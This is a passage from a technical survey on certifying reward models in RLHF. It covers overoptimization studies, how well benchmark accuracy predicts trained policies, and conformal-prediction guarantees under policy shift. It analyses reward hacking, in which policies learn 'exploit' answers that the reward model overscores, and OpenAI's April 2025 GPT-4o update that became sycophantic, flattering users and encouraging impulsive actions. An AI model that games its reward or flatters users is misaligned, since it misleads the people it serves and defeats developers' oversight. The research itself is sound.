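Some newer methods use the reward model's own scores to label the policy's responses. R2M, from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* by Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), gives the reward model access to the policy's internal representations, then treats the highest-scoring response in each group as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. SAVE, from *The Flip Side of RLHF* by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), labels a response as good if it scores above the policy's expected score for that prompt. It raised average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.7% to 54.2%.

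Neither method can find an error at the top of the reward model's ranking. In the three-answer example, the exploit scores 6, so both methods would label it the best answer in any group that contains it. An optimized policy may naturally produce the responses that are hardest for the reward model to score correctly, which is SAVE's rationale, but those responses correct the reward model only if their labels come from another source.

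### What the old data never contained

Liu and colleagues point out that an optimized policy may favour responses that were rare in or absent from the preference data. Reweighting can help with rare responses, because the data contain some labels for them. But a weight multiplies the loss on an observed pair, so it cannot be applied to a response that appears in no pair.

More sophisticated reweighting cannot solve this problem. If the old data don't contain the exploit, two populations of raters can agree about every response in the data even though one dislikes the exploit and the other thinks it is the best answer. Both populations would produce the same labels, and the policies' probabilities and the unlabelled new responses would also be the same. Any method that uses only this information returns the same reward model for both populations, so it must be wrong about the exploit for at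 least one of them.

When responses are long, those the current policy produces are usually absent from the reward model's training data. Suppose nearly all of them are e^50 times more likely than they were under the reference policy. Their combined probability under the reference policy was then about 2 × 10^−22, so even the 557,000 responses in OCRM's dataset would almost certainly include none of them. A neural network may still score them correctly by generalizing from similar responses, but its accuracy then depends on which similarities it has learned.

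| Method | What it needs | What remains uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | New labels in every round | Scores on the responses of the policy trained last |
| OCRM | Both policies' probabilities for the old responses | Scores on responses missing from the old data |
| DIAL | Unlabelled responses from the current policy | Whether people's preferences carry over to new responses with similar representations |

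New labels are expensive, but a small number may be enough to find a common exploit. In the confidence example, the new policy produces the exploit in 12.3% of its answers, so 30 rated answers have a 98% chance of including at least one exploit. Reaching the same chance with answers from the reference policy would take about 3,900 ratings.

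## How well reward-model test scores predict the trained policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy on a benchmark and treat a high score as an informal certificate. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because the reward model only approximates its data and the data only partly capture what people want.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that tests on fixed data cannot certify that a correction to a reward model will help. Test scores could still predict the trained policy's performance well in practice, since real reward models may fail in more regular ways than a proof has to allow for. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists correlation with that performance among the criteria for a good benchmark. Several teams have measured that correlation by optimizing policies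 against many reward models.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran a simpler test that needs no policy. They took a reward model trained on English summaries, translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and measured the model's accuracy and calibration error. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its preferences and the share of them that are right.

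| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would get 50%, so translating both the prompts and the responses removed about a third of the reward model's advantage over guessing. Unfamiliar responses reduced accuracy much more than unfamiliar prompts did, which is a problem for RLHF because training changes the policy's responses.

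LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. With light damage to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on clean text. They acknowledge that the original preference labels may no longer apply to badly garbled responses. The reward model's confidence was therefore most likely to mislead a developer when responses were only slightly unfamiliar.

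One proposed warning signal for unfamiliar pairs is −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and a high value means unfamiliar. With English prompts, the signal was higher for a translated pair of responses than for an English pair about 73% of the time. Optimization would make the signal unreliable, because it raises the scores and the signal falls as they rise. In the three-answer example, a pair of ordinary answers gets −0.7 and a pair of exploits gets −6.7, so the signal wrongly marks the exploits as the most familiar pair.

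These drops in accuracy show that the score depends on the test distribution, but they may greatly understate the drop after training, because training pushes the policy toward the reward model's mistakes and translation and random typos don't. The more recent *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It transforms benchmark inputs, for example with typos and paraphrases, to find out how much of the recent rise in benchmark scores comes from overfitting. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that RLHF applies the reward model only to the training prompts and the current policy's responses, so accuracy on very different prompts or responses may be misleading.

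### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data, after randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each of the ten then served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as learned rewards, for a total of 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against both models with identical settings and computed

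(gain in gold reward from optimizing the learned reward) / (gain in gold reward from optimizing the gold reward)

A value of 1 means the imperfect reward model caused no loss in performance, and a negative value means the policy got worse. Wen's team used best-of-N and PPO (without a KL penalty), then compared this ratio with the learned reward's accuracy on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time.

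| | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Kendall's coefficient is the easiest to interpret. If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.47 means that the more accurate of two reward models led to the better PPO policy about 73% of the time. The figure is 83% for best-of-N and would be 50% by chance.

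The experiment probably overstates how well accuracy predicts the trained policy. All ten reward models had the same base model and training data and differed mainly in the amount of random label noise. Reward models from different developers also differ in their biases, which accuracy measures less well.

There is a case in which accuracy would tell a developer everything. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, each extra point of learned reward brings a constant fraction D of a point of true reward, as in the earlier discussion of the gold-model curves. Take two random responses. The difference in their true rewards and the difference in their learned rewards have a correlation of √D. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so

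accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√D) / π

An accuracy of 80% gives D = 0.65, and 90% gives D = 0.90. A developer could determine the value of optimization directly from the benchmark, and the true reward would never fall.

Wen and colleagues calculated this relationship numerically and found reward models that did not fit it. The gold reward hardly fell as N increased in best-of-N sampling when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it eventually fell for nearly every learned reward model when 15% of the gold model's training labels were flipped. Pairs of gold and learned reward models with similar accuracy behaved very differently. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot make the true reward fall, so where it fell, the errors must have had a different distribution, such as one with heavy tails, or have depended on the true reward, neither of which can be determined from accuracy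 alone.

### Which responses belong in the test

Wen and colleagues found that testing reward models on responses from the policy about to be trained did not clearly improve how well test scores predicted the optimized policy. For PPO, the Spearman correlation was 0.65 with the starting policy's responses and 0.61 with RewardBench's original responses, a difference within the margin of error. For best-of-N, it was 0.64 with the starting policy's responses and 0.75 with RewardBench's. Testing on the starting policy's responses still doesn't cover the responses the policy produces after optimization.

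The quality of the test responses mattered more. The most predictive tests compared middling responses with poor ones for best-of-N, and the best responses with middling ones for PPO. Wen's team attributes the difference to PPO optimizing more aggressively, so that more of the policy's responses rank near the top of the gold ranking. This fits the transfer bounds, which weight each error by how often the optimized policy produces the responses where it occurs.

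Using five responses per prompt instead of two also helped slightly. The correlation between accuracy and the PPO outcome rose from 0.64 to 0.67, and the best alternative measure reached 0.69. But five responses need more labels. When Wen's team held the number of pairwise comparisons fixed, extra responses per prompt helped for best-of-N, with quickly diminishing returns, and had no clear advantage for PPO. Calibration error barely predicted outcomes, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

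Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied the design of the test in more detail. They used mathematics problems, where a correct answer can serve as the true reward and no gold model is necessary. They took 14 public reward models and two policies and measured each reward model's "degree of overoptimization":

γ = (area between the curves f and g) / (area under f)

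Here f is the true reward that best-of-N reaches when a gold model picks the response, and g is the true reward it reaches when the reward model under test picks. Both curves run from no optimization to N = 1,024. γ measures the whole shortfall of g below f, so it is zero when the reward model selects as well as the gold model and, despite its name, can be large even if g never falls. Measuring γ takes a lot of compute because each reward model has to score more than 500,000 responses.

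Kim and colleagues therefore tried 16 designs for a test that takes little compute and whose scores track γ. The table lists six of them with their r², the share of the variation in γ across reward models that the test score explains.

| Right responses | Wrong responses | Scoring | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, by a person | One, by GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
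| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | One pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One by GPT-4o, in three styles | One by GPT-4o, in three styles | Average of nine pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Average of nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Every right one must beat every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

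The design in the top row is the mathematics part of RewardBench. Its scores are unrelated to γ, partly because its correct and wrong answers differ in length. The correct human solutions average 219 tokens, while GPT-4o's rewritten versions average 407 and GPT-4's wrong answers are also long. A reward model can therefore do well by preferring short answers, whether or not it can recognize a mistake. Restyling one answer three times, as the RM-Bench benchmark does, added much less than collecting answers from several language models.

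The high r² values call for some caution. Kim et al. found that γ strongly predicts best-of-64 accuracy, but both measures come from selecting among sampled answers, partly on the same problems, so a strong correlation was almost inevitable. PPO provides a more independent check. γ explained over 70% of the variation between PPO-trained policies, which is impressive given how differently PPO works from best-of-64 selection.

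The tests that tracked γ best were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design had an r² of about 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another reached 0.83 for PPO. Kim's team see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They also suggest that the gap arises because the strict scoring rule fails a reward model for one misplaced answer, while PPO depends on the quality of the whole training signal. But they ran PPO with only ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other, so the gap could be due to chance.

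They also tested code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. Their design predicted the results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. In the safety test, higher RM-Bench scores went with clearly worse results.

### Best-of-N and PPO disagree

Ivison and colleagues warned in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) that reward models with quite different benchmark scores can lead to equally good PPO policies. Malik and colleagues investigated this with RewardBench 2, whose prompts do not overlap with the tasks they used to evaluate policies.

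The benchmark score predicted best-of-N performance well. Each of 113 reward models picked one of 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. Average performance across seven tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that reward models with higher scores on its own benchmark gave better best-of-N results in code and mathematics.

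For PPO, they trained the same starting model against 17 reward models. Its average score on nine tasks before training was 54.1. Four of the reward models illustrate the range of results. (The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
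| Built on Tulu, highest benchmark score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tulu, much lower benchmark score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 responses, but PPO training against it barely improved the policy. Training against a Tulu reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark produced one of the best policies.

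Malik's team attribute the failure to a difference in lineage between the policy and the reward models. The policy and the better-performing reward models all came from Tulu, while the reward models with the top test scores came from Llama Instruct. Both lines start from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so on this account a difference in later training was enough to cause the failure. The team did not test more distant pairs, such as a Qwen reward model with a Tulu policy, because their PPO setup required both models to use the same tokenizer. Two Tulu reward models whose training prompts differed from the PPO prompts also did worse than the others, at 57.0 and 58.5.

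Nobody has established why lineage matters. Malik's team found that reward models score text from their own base model slightly higher, which could push a policy toward text typical of another model, but they did not test whether this explains the poor PPO results. The effect may also not be general. In the Qwen and Llama experiment by Wang and colleagues, matching the reward model to the policy's family made little difference to the share of the gain in learned reward that the gold reward did not support.

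Across the 17 reward models, the scores that Malik and colleagues report give these Pearson correlations with the benchmark:

| Reward models included | Number | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All except the three trained on flipped labels | 14 | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Those that match the policy and its prompts | 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| The matching ones, except the three trained on flipped labels | 9 | 0.72 | −0.26 |

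The correlation between benchmark score and PPO policy performance is 0.72 across all the reward models, but −0.72 when three deliberately bad ones are left out. The benchmark easily identifies reward models that nobody would use. Among the plausible ones, higher scores went with worse policies, mainly because the top scorers had a different lineage from the policy. The nine plausible models with a matching lineage produced PPO results between 59.5 and 60.7, so there was little difference to predict.

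Malik's team reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, choosing it by performance on the tasks themselves. A policy that peaked at 60 and then collapsed would therefore look the same as one that stayed at 60. The narrow range suggests that any decent reward model is good enough if developers can measure the true reward accurately enough to stop at the peak.

### Why best-of-N is easier to predict

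The strong results for best-of-N are good evidence that benchmark scores are meaningful. In the benchmark, a reward model picks one response out of four, and in best-of-16 it picks one out of 16. The optimized policy can only give a response that the reference policy has just written. By the earlier bound, best-of-16 can increase the average error at most 16-fold. In the three-answer example, it chooses the exploit 1.6% of the time.

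PPO has no such limit. It also responds to the size of the scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. As Malik and colleagues note, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* finds that how well RLHF works depends on both the reward model's accuracy and the variance of the scores it gives to a policy's responses.

The correlation of 0.87 also depends on the choice of language model. Malik's team deliberately used a fairly weak one, because stronger models got more of their 16 answers right, which left the reward models less to choose between and made the results less informative. A test at N = 16 may also end before the reward model's worst errors affect the results. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, gold reward under best-of-N typically peaked at much larger N.

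### Human votes on nine trained policies

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured policy performance with human votes, rather than the gold models or automatic tests used in the studies above. They had nine strong reward models each label responses to the same 8,000 prompts. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels with DPO and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. They collected 12,190 votes over six days.

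The untrained model had a rating of 1,178. The best policy reached 1,216, but four of the nine ended between 1,172 and 1,176, no better than the untrained model. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, led to the lowest rating. In the InternLM2 family, the 7-billion-parameter reward model led to a rating of 1,204 and the 20-billion-parameter one to 1,173.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings. Frick and colleagues' own benchmark predicted them much better, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77, and simple accuracy on individual human votes outperformed more elaborate statistics. A reward model's score in its weakest category was a better predictor than its average score. When Frick and colleagues standardized the scores in categories such as coding and mathematics and gave most weight to the lowest, the correlation rose to 0.80. They suggest that a policy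 can exploit a weakness in any one domain, and that such a weakness would not show up in an average.

Nine reward models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and that is too optimistic because Frick's team compared many combinations of measures and categories before reporting the best. The benchmark also has an advantage in this test because its human preference data come from Chatbot Arena, as do most of the training prompts and all the final votes. Frick's team add that DPO on a fixed set of responses may be less prone to overoptimization than PPO, so their results may not carry over to PPO.

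### From many reward models to one

Even a strong correlation across a group of reward models leaves a developer with considerable uncertainty about any one of them. If the relationship is linear, the spread in performance among reward models with the same score is √(1 − r²) times the overall spread. That is 49% for the best-of-N correlation of 0.87 and 77% for the PPO correlation of 0.64 that Wen's team measured. With PPO, then, knowing a reward model's accuracy removes less than a quarter of the uncertainty about the policy trained against it.

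A correlation also doesn't measure how well the policies perform. If every policy in the human-voting experiment had ended 100 points lower, the correlation would still have been 0.77, even though every reward model would have made the policy worse. A certificate has to give a minimum performance for the policy trained against a particular reward model, and none of these studies estimates one.

A correlation found in one set of reward models applies to new ones only if they resemble that set, and tuning a reward model to raise its score makes it less like them. Malik and colleagues see possible signs of this. Scores on the original RewardBench and on RewardBench 2 agreed less well for other developers' reward models than for the team's own, which had not been tuned to either benchmark in the same way. Checking several benchmarks offers little protection. Across the 17 reward models in the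 PPO experiment, the five benchmarks they compared had correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 with each other, and none of their scores distinguished the reward models that would fail.

A very low score is still a good reason to reject a reward model, and a high one is a reasonable basis for shortlisting it, especially for best-of-N. For PPO, Malik's team recommend that developers copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model and prompts, rather than download the reward model itself. This produces a new reward model, whose benchmark score is again only a prediction of how well the trained policy will perform.

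### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Similar problems arose in a deployed system when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed OpenAI's checks.

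OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed the use of memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made this worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

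Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, where a small share of users receives the new model, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the model.

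The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI first explained publicly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests look good.

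The A/B tests measured the new policy's own responses, so a change of distribution between testing and release cannot easily explain why they did not detect the problem. But the measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal came from. If training had taught the model to win approval with flattery, the flattery would have improved its ratings in the test too. Testing on the right distribution does not help much if the test has the same flaw as the reward.

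The case is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled test of a certificate. OpenAI did not publish an accuracy score for any reward model, so there is no certified property to compare with the outcome, and the checks it describes were run on the finished policy. Several things changed at once, and OpenAI reported no experiment that removed only the user-feedback signal. Lambert says this signal overpowered the main rewards, and suggests as an intuition that reinforcement learning favours whichever objective is easiest to improve. OpenAI's account is compatible with that explanation, but also with the possibility that the reward model predicted users' ratings perfectly and the ratings were a poor measure of what was good for users.

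## Guarantees that are renewed as the policy moves

Developers can limit each policy update to what they can certify with their labelled data, or pause training periodically to certify again, instead of relying on a test done before training. Most of these methods build on conformal prediction, which Pan and colleagues used to get intervals from a reward model.

### Split conformal prediction

In the simplest version, developers set aside n calibration responses whose true rewards R they know and which were not used to train the reward model. They compute the error |r − R| for each, where r is the reward model's score, and let q be the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 calibration responses and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. The interval for a new response's true reward runs from r − q to r + q. If the new response is exchangeable with the calibration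 responses, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, so it is at most q with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds however inaccurate the reward model is, but an inaccurate model produces wide intervals.

In the three-answer example, the reward model is exactly right except on the exploit, so 99 answers from the reference policy almost certainly give q = 0 and therefore intervals of zero width. After training at β = 1, these intervals contain the true reward only 74.4% of the time instead of the promised 90%.

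### Feedback covariate shift

Training breaks exchangeability because the new policy gives some responses more often than the old one did. If that were the only problem, developers could correct for it with probability ratios. Suppose we have two responses, a and b, one from the old policy and one from the new, and have forgotten which is which. The probability that a came from the new policy is

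π_old(b) · π_new(a) / [π_old(b) · π_new(a) + π_old(a) · π_new(b)] = w(a) / [w(a) + w(b)]

where w = π_new/π_old. Weighting each calibration error by w therefore restores the guarantee.

But the new policy usually also depends on the old responses, because developers used them to train or choose it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this feedback covariate shift, which Fannjiang and another team first formalized in 2022. If two of those responses had arrived in the opposite order, the new policy could have been different. An exact correction therefore has to consider every order in which the responses could have arrived, and 20 responses have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders.

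### Capping how far the policy may move

Prinster and colleagues start from a policy π₀ that developers already know to be safe and find out how far a new policy may depart from it. Safety here means that the average of some loss is at most α. The loss could be 1 when a response contains a false claim and 0 otherwise. The method has five steps:

1. The developers label responses from the safe policy with their losses.
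2. They train a new policy π in any way they like.
3. For a cap c, they define a policy with probabilities proportional to min(π, c · π₀). (The paper's symbol for c is β.) A very small cap gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives π.
4. They raise c in small steps. At each step they estimate the capped policy's loss from the weighted labels, and add a term that assumes the next response will have the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss.
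5. They stop before the estimate exceeds α and deploy the policy with the last acceptable cap.

Starting the search from the safe end matters because the loss may not rise steadily with c. A search from the other end could stop at a cap that looks acceptable by chance.

The theorem bounds the deployed policy's expected loss by

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in the cap when one calibration response is replaced by another. For a yes-or-no loss and α = 1%, an ε of 0.1 raises the bound to 10.9%, so a strict limit requires a very stable cap. The theorem also assumes that the safe policy really is safe, that the prompts keep the same distribution, and that the weights are exact. In practice, Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights by treating all past policies as one mixture.

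The method is not specific to harmful content. Developers could set the loss to 1 whenever a reward model's interval misses the true reward, and the theorem would then certify the intervals on the new policy's own responses.

The cap works well on the three answers. Suppose the loss is 1 for the exploit and 0 for the others, and the limit is 1%. For the policy trained at β = 1, a cap of 7.5 cuts the exploit's share from 25.6% to 1% and raises the true reward from −0.084 to 0.220, well above the reference policy's 0.099. The cap also helps the policy trained at β = 0.5, which gives the exploit 99% of the time. With a cap of 0.1, that policy has a true reward of 0.437, because it strongly prefers the good answer to the other non-exploit answer. To sample from either capped policy, developers can draw answers from the reference policy and reject about nine in ten.

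Finding the right cap is harder. A sample of 1,000 reference answers may miss the exploit, and if it does, the weighted estimate of the loss is zero for every cap. The worst-case term in step 4 prevents a disaster. If the developers know how large the exploit's weight is, that term alone stops the search at a cap of 7.5. They don't need a label for the exploit, since the method assumes the worst about it. But Prinster and colleagues estimate the largest weight from samples. The new policy's own answers would reveal the exploit's weight, because a quarter of them are exploits, but the 1,000 calibration answers might not.

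Prinster and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter language model over several rounds to write sequences of 32 tokens, a synthetic stand-in for protein design. Without a cap, more than 80% of the sequences soon broke the rules of the task. With the cap, the share of invalid sequences stayed under control and the best sequences kept improving. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the policy wasted fewer attempts. The method also kept violations near a 20% limit when it chose training data for three regression problems. These tests show that the procedure can work through repeated updates, but a 60% limit is very loose, and none involved a reward model learned from human preferences.

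### From average risk to high probability

The guarantee for a capped policy is an average over the calibration sets that developers might have drawn, so coverage with a particular set can be lower than promised. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) points out that this happens for about half of all large calibration sets even in ordinary split conformal prediction with no shift. Without a shift, the shortfall is usually small and easy to fix. With 1,000 calibration responses, aiming for 93.9% coverage gives at least 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets.

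*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims for a similar guarantee when each policy learns from data that earlier policies collected. In every round, the probability that the deployed policy's risk exceeds α should be at most δ. The method chooses from a fixed list of candidates, such as versions of the latest policy at different sampling temperatures.

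To estimate each candidate's risk, they make a table with a row for every policy and a column for every response so far, plus a column for a hypothetical next response with the worst possible loss. Each cell holds the probability that the row's policy gives the column's response. They rescale the rows and columns in turn until each one adds up to 1, and the candidate's row then gives approximate weights for the observed losses. This replaces the sum over all possible orders. The table uses the policies that were actually trained, although the same data in another order would have produced different ones.

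They then add a safety margin to account for choosing among several candidates. If 20 unsafe candidates each had an independent 10% chance of looking safe, at least one would look safe 88% of the time. To set the margin, Guo and colleagues multiply each response's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a normal distribution, add up the results for each candidate, and record the largest sum. They repeat this many times and use the 1 − δ quantile of the recorded sums as the margin. A candidate is eligible only if its estimated risk plus the margin is at most α. If none is eligible, the developers deploy a fallback policy that they know to be safe.

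The proof bounds the failure probability by δ only in the limit of many rounds. It also requires every policy to give every action at least a fixed minimum probability. This requirement is reasonable when the actions are a few possible diagnoses, but not when they are responses hundreds of tokens long.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and a set of safety questions that a language model could decline to answer. On all three tasks, it had the lowest risk of the methods compared and stayed within the limit at least as often as required. The first two tasks had feedback between data and policy, but the language-model test used a series of checkpoints fixed in advance, so the policy's changes did not depend on the calibration data.

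### A margin for the gap between successive policies

Using a certificate to choose a policy can make the policy unsafe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from control engineering, where a controller steers a physical system using a learned model of how the system moves. The controller allows for model errors up to some margin. This is circular because the margin determines the controller, the controller determines where the system goes, and the model's error depends on where the system goes.

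In their example, a position x has to stay at or above zero. The learned model predicts that x moves at speed u when the controller applies a push of u, but x actually moves at −(1 + x)u, in the opposite direction. The calibration runs all use a constant push of −0.3, which moves x upward, so every run is safe. With α = 0.1 and runs lasting two units of time, the 90% quantile of the model's error is 1.34. A controller that allows for this error pushes harder in the direction the model predicts is safe, and x falls below zero in every run. The larger push also raises the model's error above 1.34 every time, so the error bound that was correct for the old controller fails for the new one.

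Their repair adds the most that the error could grow during the update:

next margin ≥ q + (largest possible increase in error from the old controller to the new one)

where q is the error quantile under the old controller. The guarantee applies to the next controller before anyone has run it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, its runs are safe with probability at least 1 − α.

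The right-hand side of the equation depends on the new controller, and so on the new margin. If the error changes by at most κ for each unit change in the margin, and κ is below 1, the equation has a simple solution. For example, if κ is 0.2, the old margin is 1 and q is 0.7, the next margin is 0.75, which is 0.7 plus 0.2 times the change of 0.25. If κ is below ⅓, the margins settle close to a fixed point, where the margin equals the error quantile produced by the controller that uses it. This resembles a performatively stable model. The available bound on κ grows exponentially with the length of a run.

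Language models lack the smoothness this method needs, which is a limit on how much the error can grow from any given starting point. A small change in probabilities can replace an ordinary answer with an exploit, which in the three-answer example raises the error on that prompt from 0 to 7. However, a small update changes only a small share of answers.

### Letting coverage fall with distance, then recalibrating

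The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. "The interval contains the true reward" is an event, so its probability can fall by at most that distance. Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, state the resulting bound for a threshold calibrated on n examples:

coverage after the shift ≥ 1 − α − total variation distance − 1/(n + 1)

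In the three-answer example at β = 1, training raises the good answer's probability from 0.100 to 0.173 and the exploit's from 0.001 to 0.256. The two increases add up to 0.328, which is the total variation distance. An 88% guarantee therefore falls to about 55%, ignoring the small last term. At β = 2 the distance is 0.070 and the guarantee falls to 81%. At β = 0.5 the distance is 0.989 and the guarantee falls to zero.

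The total variation bound can be exact. If the intervals missed the true reward on both the good answer and the exploit, coverage would be 89.9% before training and 57.1% after it, a drop of 32.8 points, which is the most the bound allows. When failures are very rare, the earlier bound based on the coverage coefficient C is better. At β = 1, if coverage is 99.9% before training, that bound guarantees 74.2% afterward, while the total variation bound guarantees only 67.1%. But if coverage starts at 88%, the bound based on C gives no guarantee.

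Total variation distance is also much easier to estimate than C. It equals the average of max(0, 1 − 1/w) over the new policy's responses, where w is again the probability ratio. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so rare, huge ratios can't dominate the average. But if nearly all the new policy's responses have become at least 20 times as likely as before, the distance is about 0.95 or more. The bound is therefore useful between two nearby checkpoints but nearly useless over a whole training run.

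C-GRPO recalibrates every 50 training steps, although for a different purpose. Standard GRPO draws a fixed number of answers to every question, such as 32. C-GRPO draws two, then four, and so on, and stops when a conformal set of plausible answers contains only one answer. To calibrate the set, Fayyazi and colleagues sample answers to 200 held-out questions and measure what fraction of the samples are answers more common than the right one. The certificate guarantees that the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, for the current policy and questions like those in the calibration set. A program checks the answers, so no reward model is involved.

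Their test of the total variation bound calibrated a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a target of 88%, and then changed the questions:

| Test questions | Estimated total variation distance | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

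Coverage fell as the questions became less familiar but stayed above the bound every time. The policy was the same in all four rows, though, so the table doesn't test what happens when optimization moves the policy. The distances are also rough, because Fayyazi and colleagues estimated them from a few features, such as how often the model solved the questions and how many words the questions shared with the calibration questions. School problems and graduate-level science questions hardly overlap, so the true distance between those two sets is close to 1 and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The estimated bound is justified only if those features determine how the conformal method behaves.

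With recalibration, coverage on new questions at the end of training was within 0.9 percentage points of the target on all six benchmarks. C-GRPO reached about the same accuracy as standard GRPO with 49% to 70% fewer training answers. When calibrated only once, at the start, C-GRPO drew 18.2 answers per question at the end of training, compared with 10.4 when recalibrated.

The targets changed during training, though, because before each calibration C-GRPO sets α to the share of questions that the current policy can't solve, plus five percentage points. The final target was 84% on GSM8K but only 44% on the graduate-level questions. The reported runs also used the same calibration questions to choose α and to set the thresholds, which violates the theorem's conditions. Fayyazi and colleagues recommend using separate sets.

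Recalibrating the guarantee on a reward model means freezing the policy, labeling fresh responses from it, and computing q again. If the prompts stay the same, the new responses are exchangeable with the frozen policy's later ones, so ordinary split conformal prediction applies without probability ratios. In the three-answer example at β = 1, about 25 of 99 fresh answers would be exploits, so q would rise from 0 to 7. The 90% guarantee would hold again, but recalibration doesn't make the reward model more accurate, and an interval of 7 points on either side of every score would be useless for choosing between answers.

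### Certifying the direction of an update

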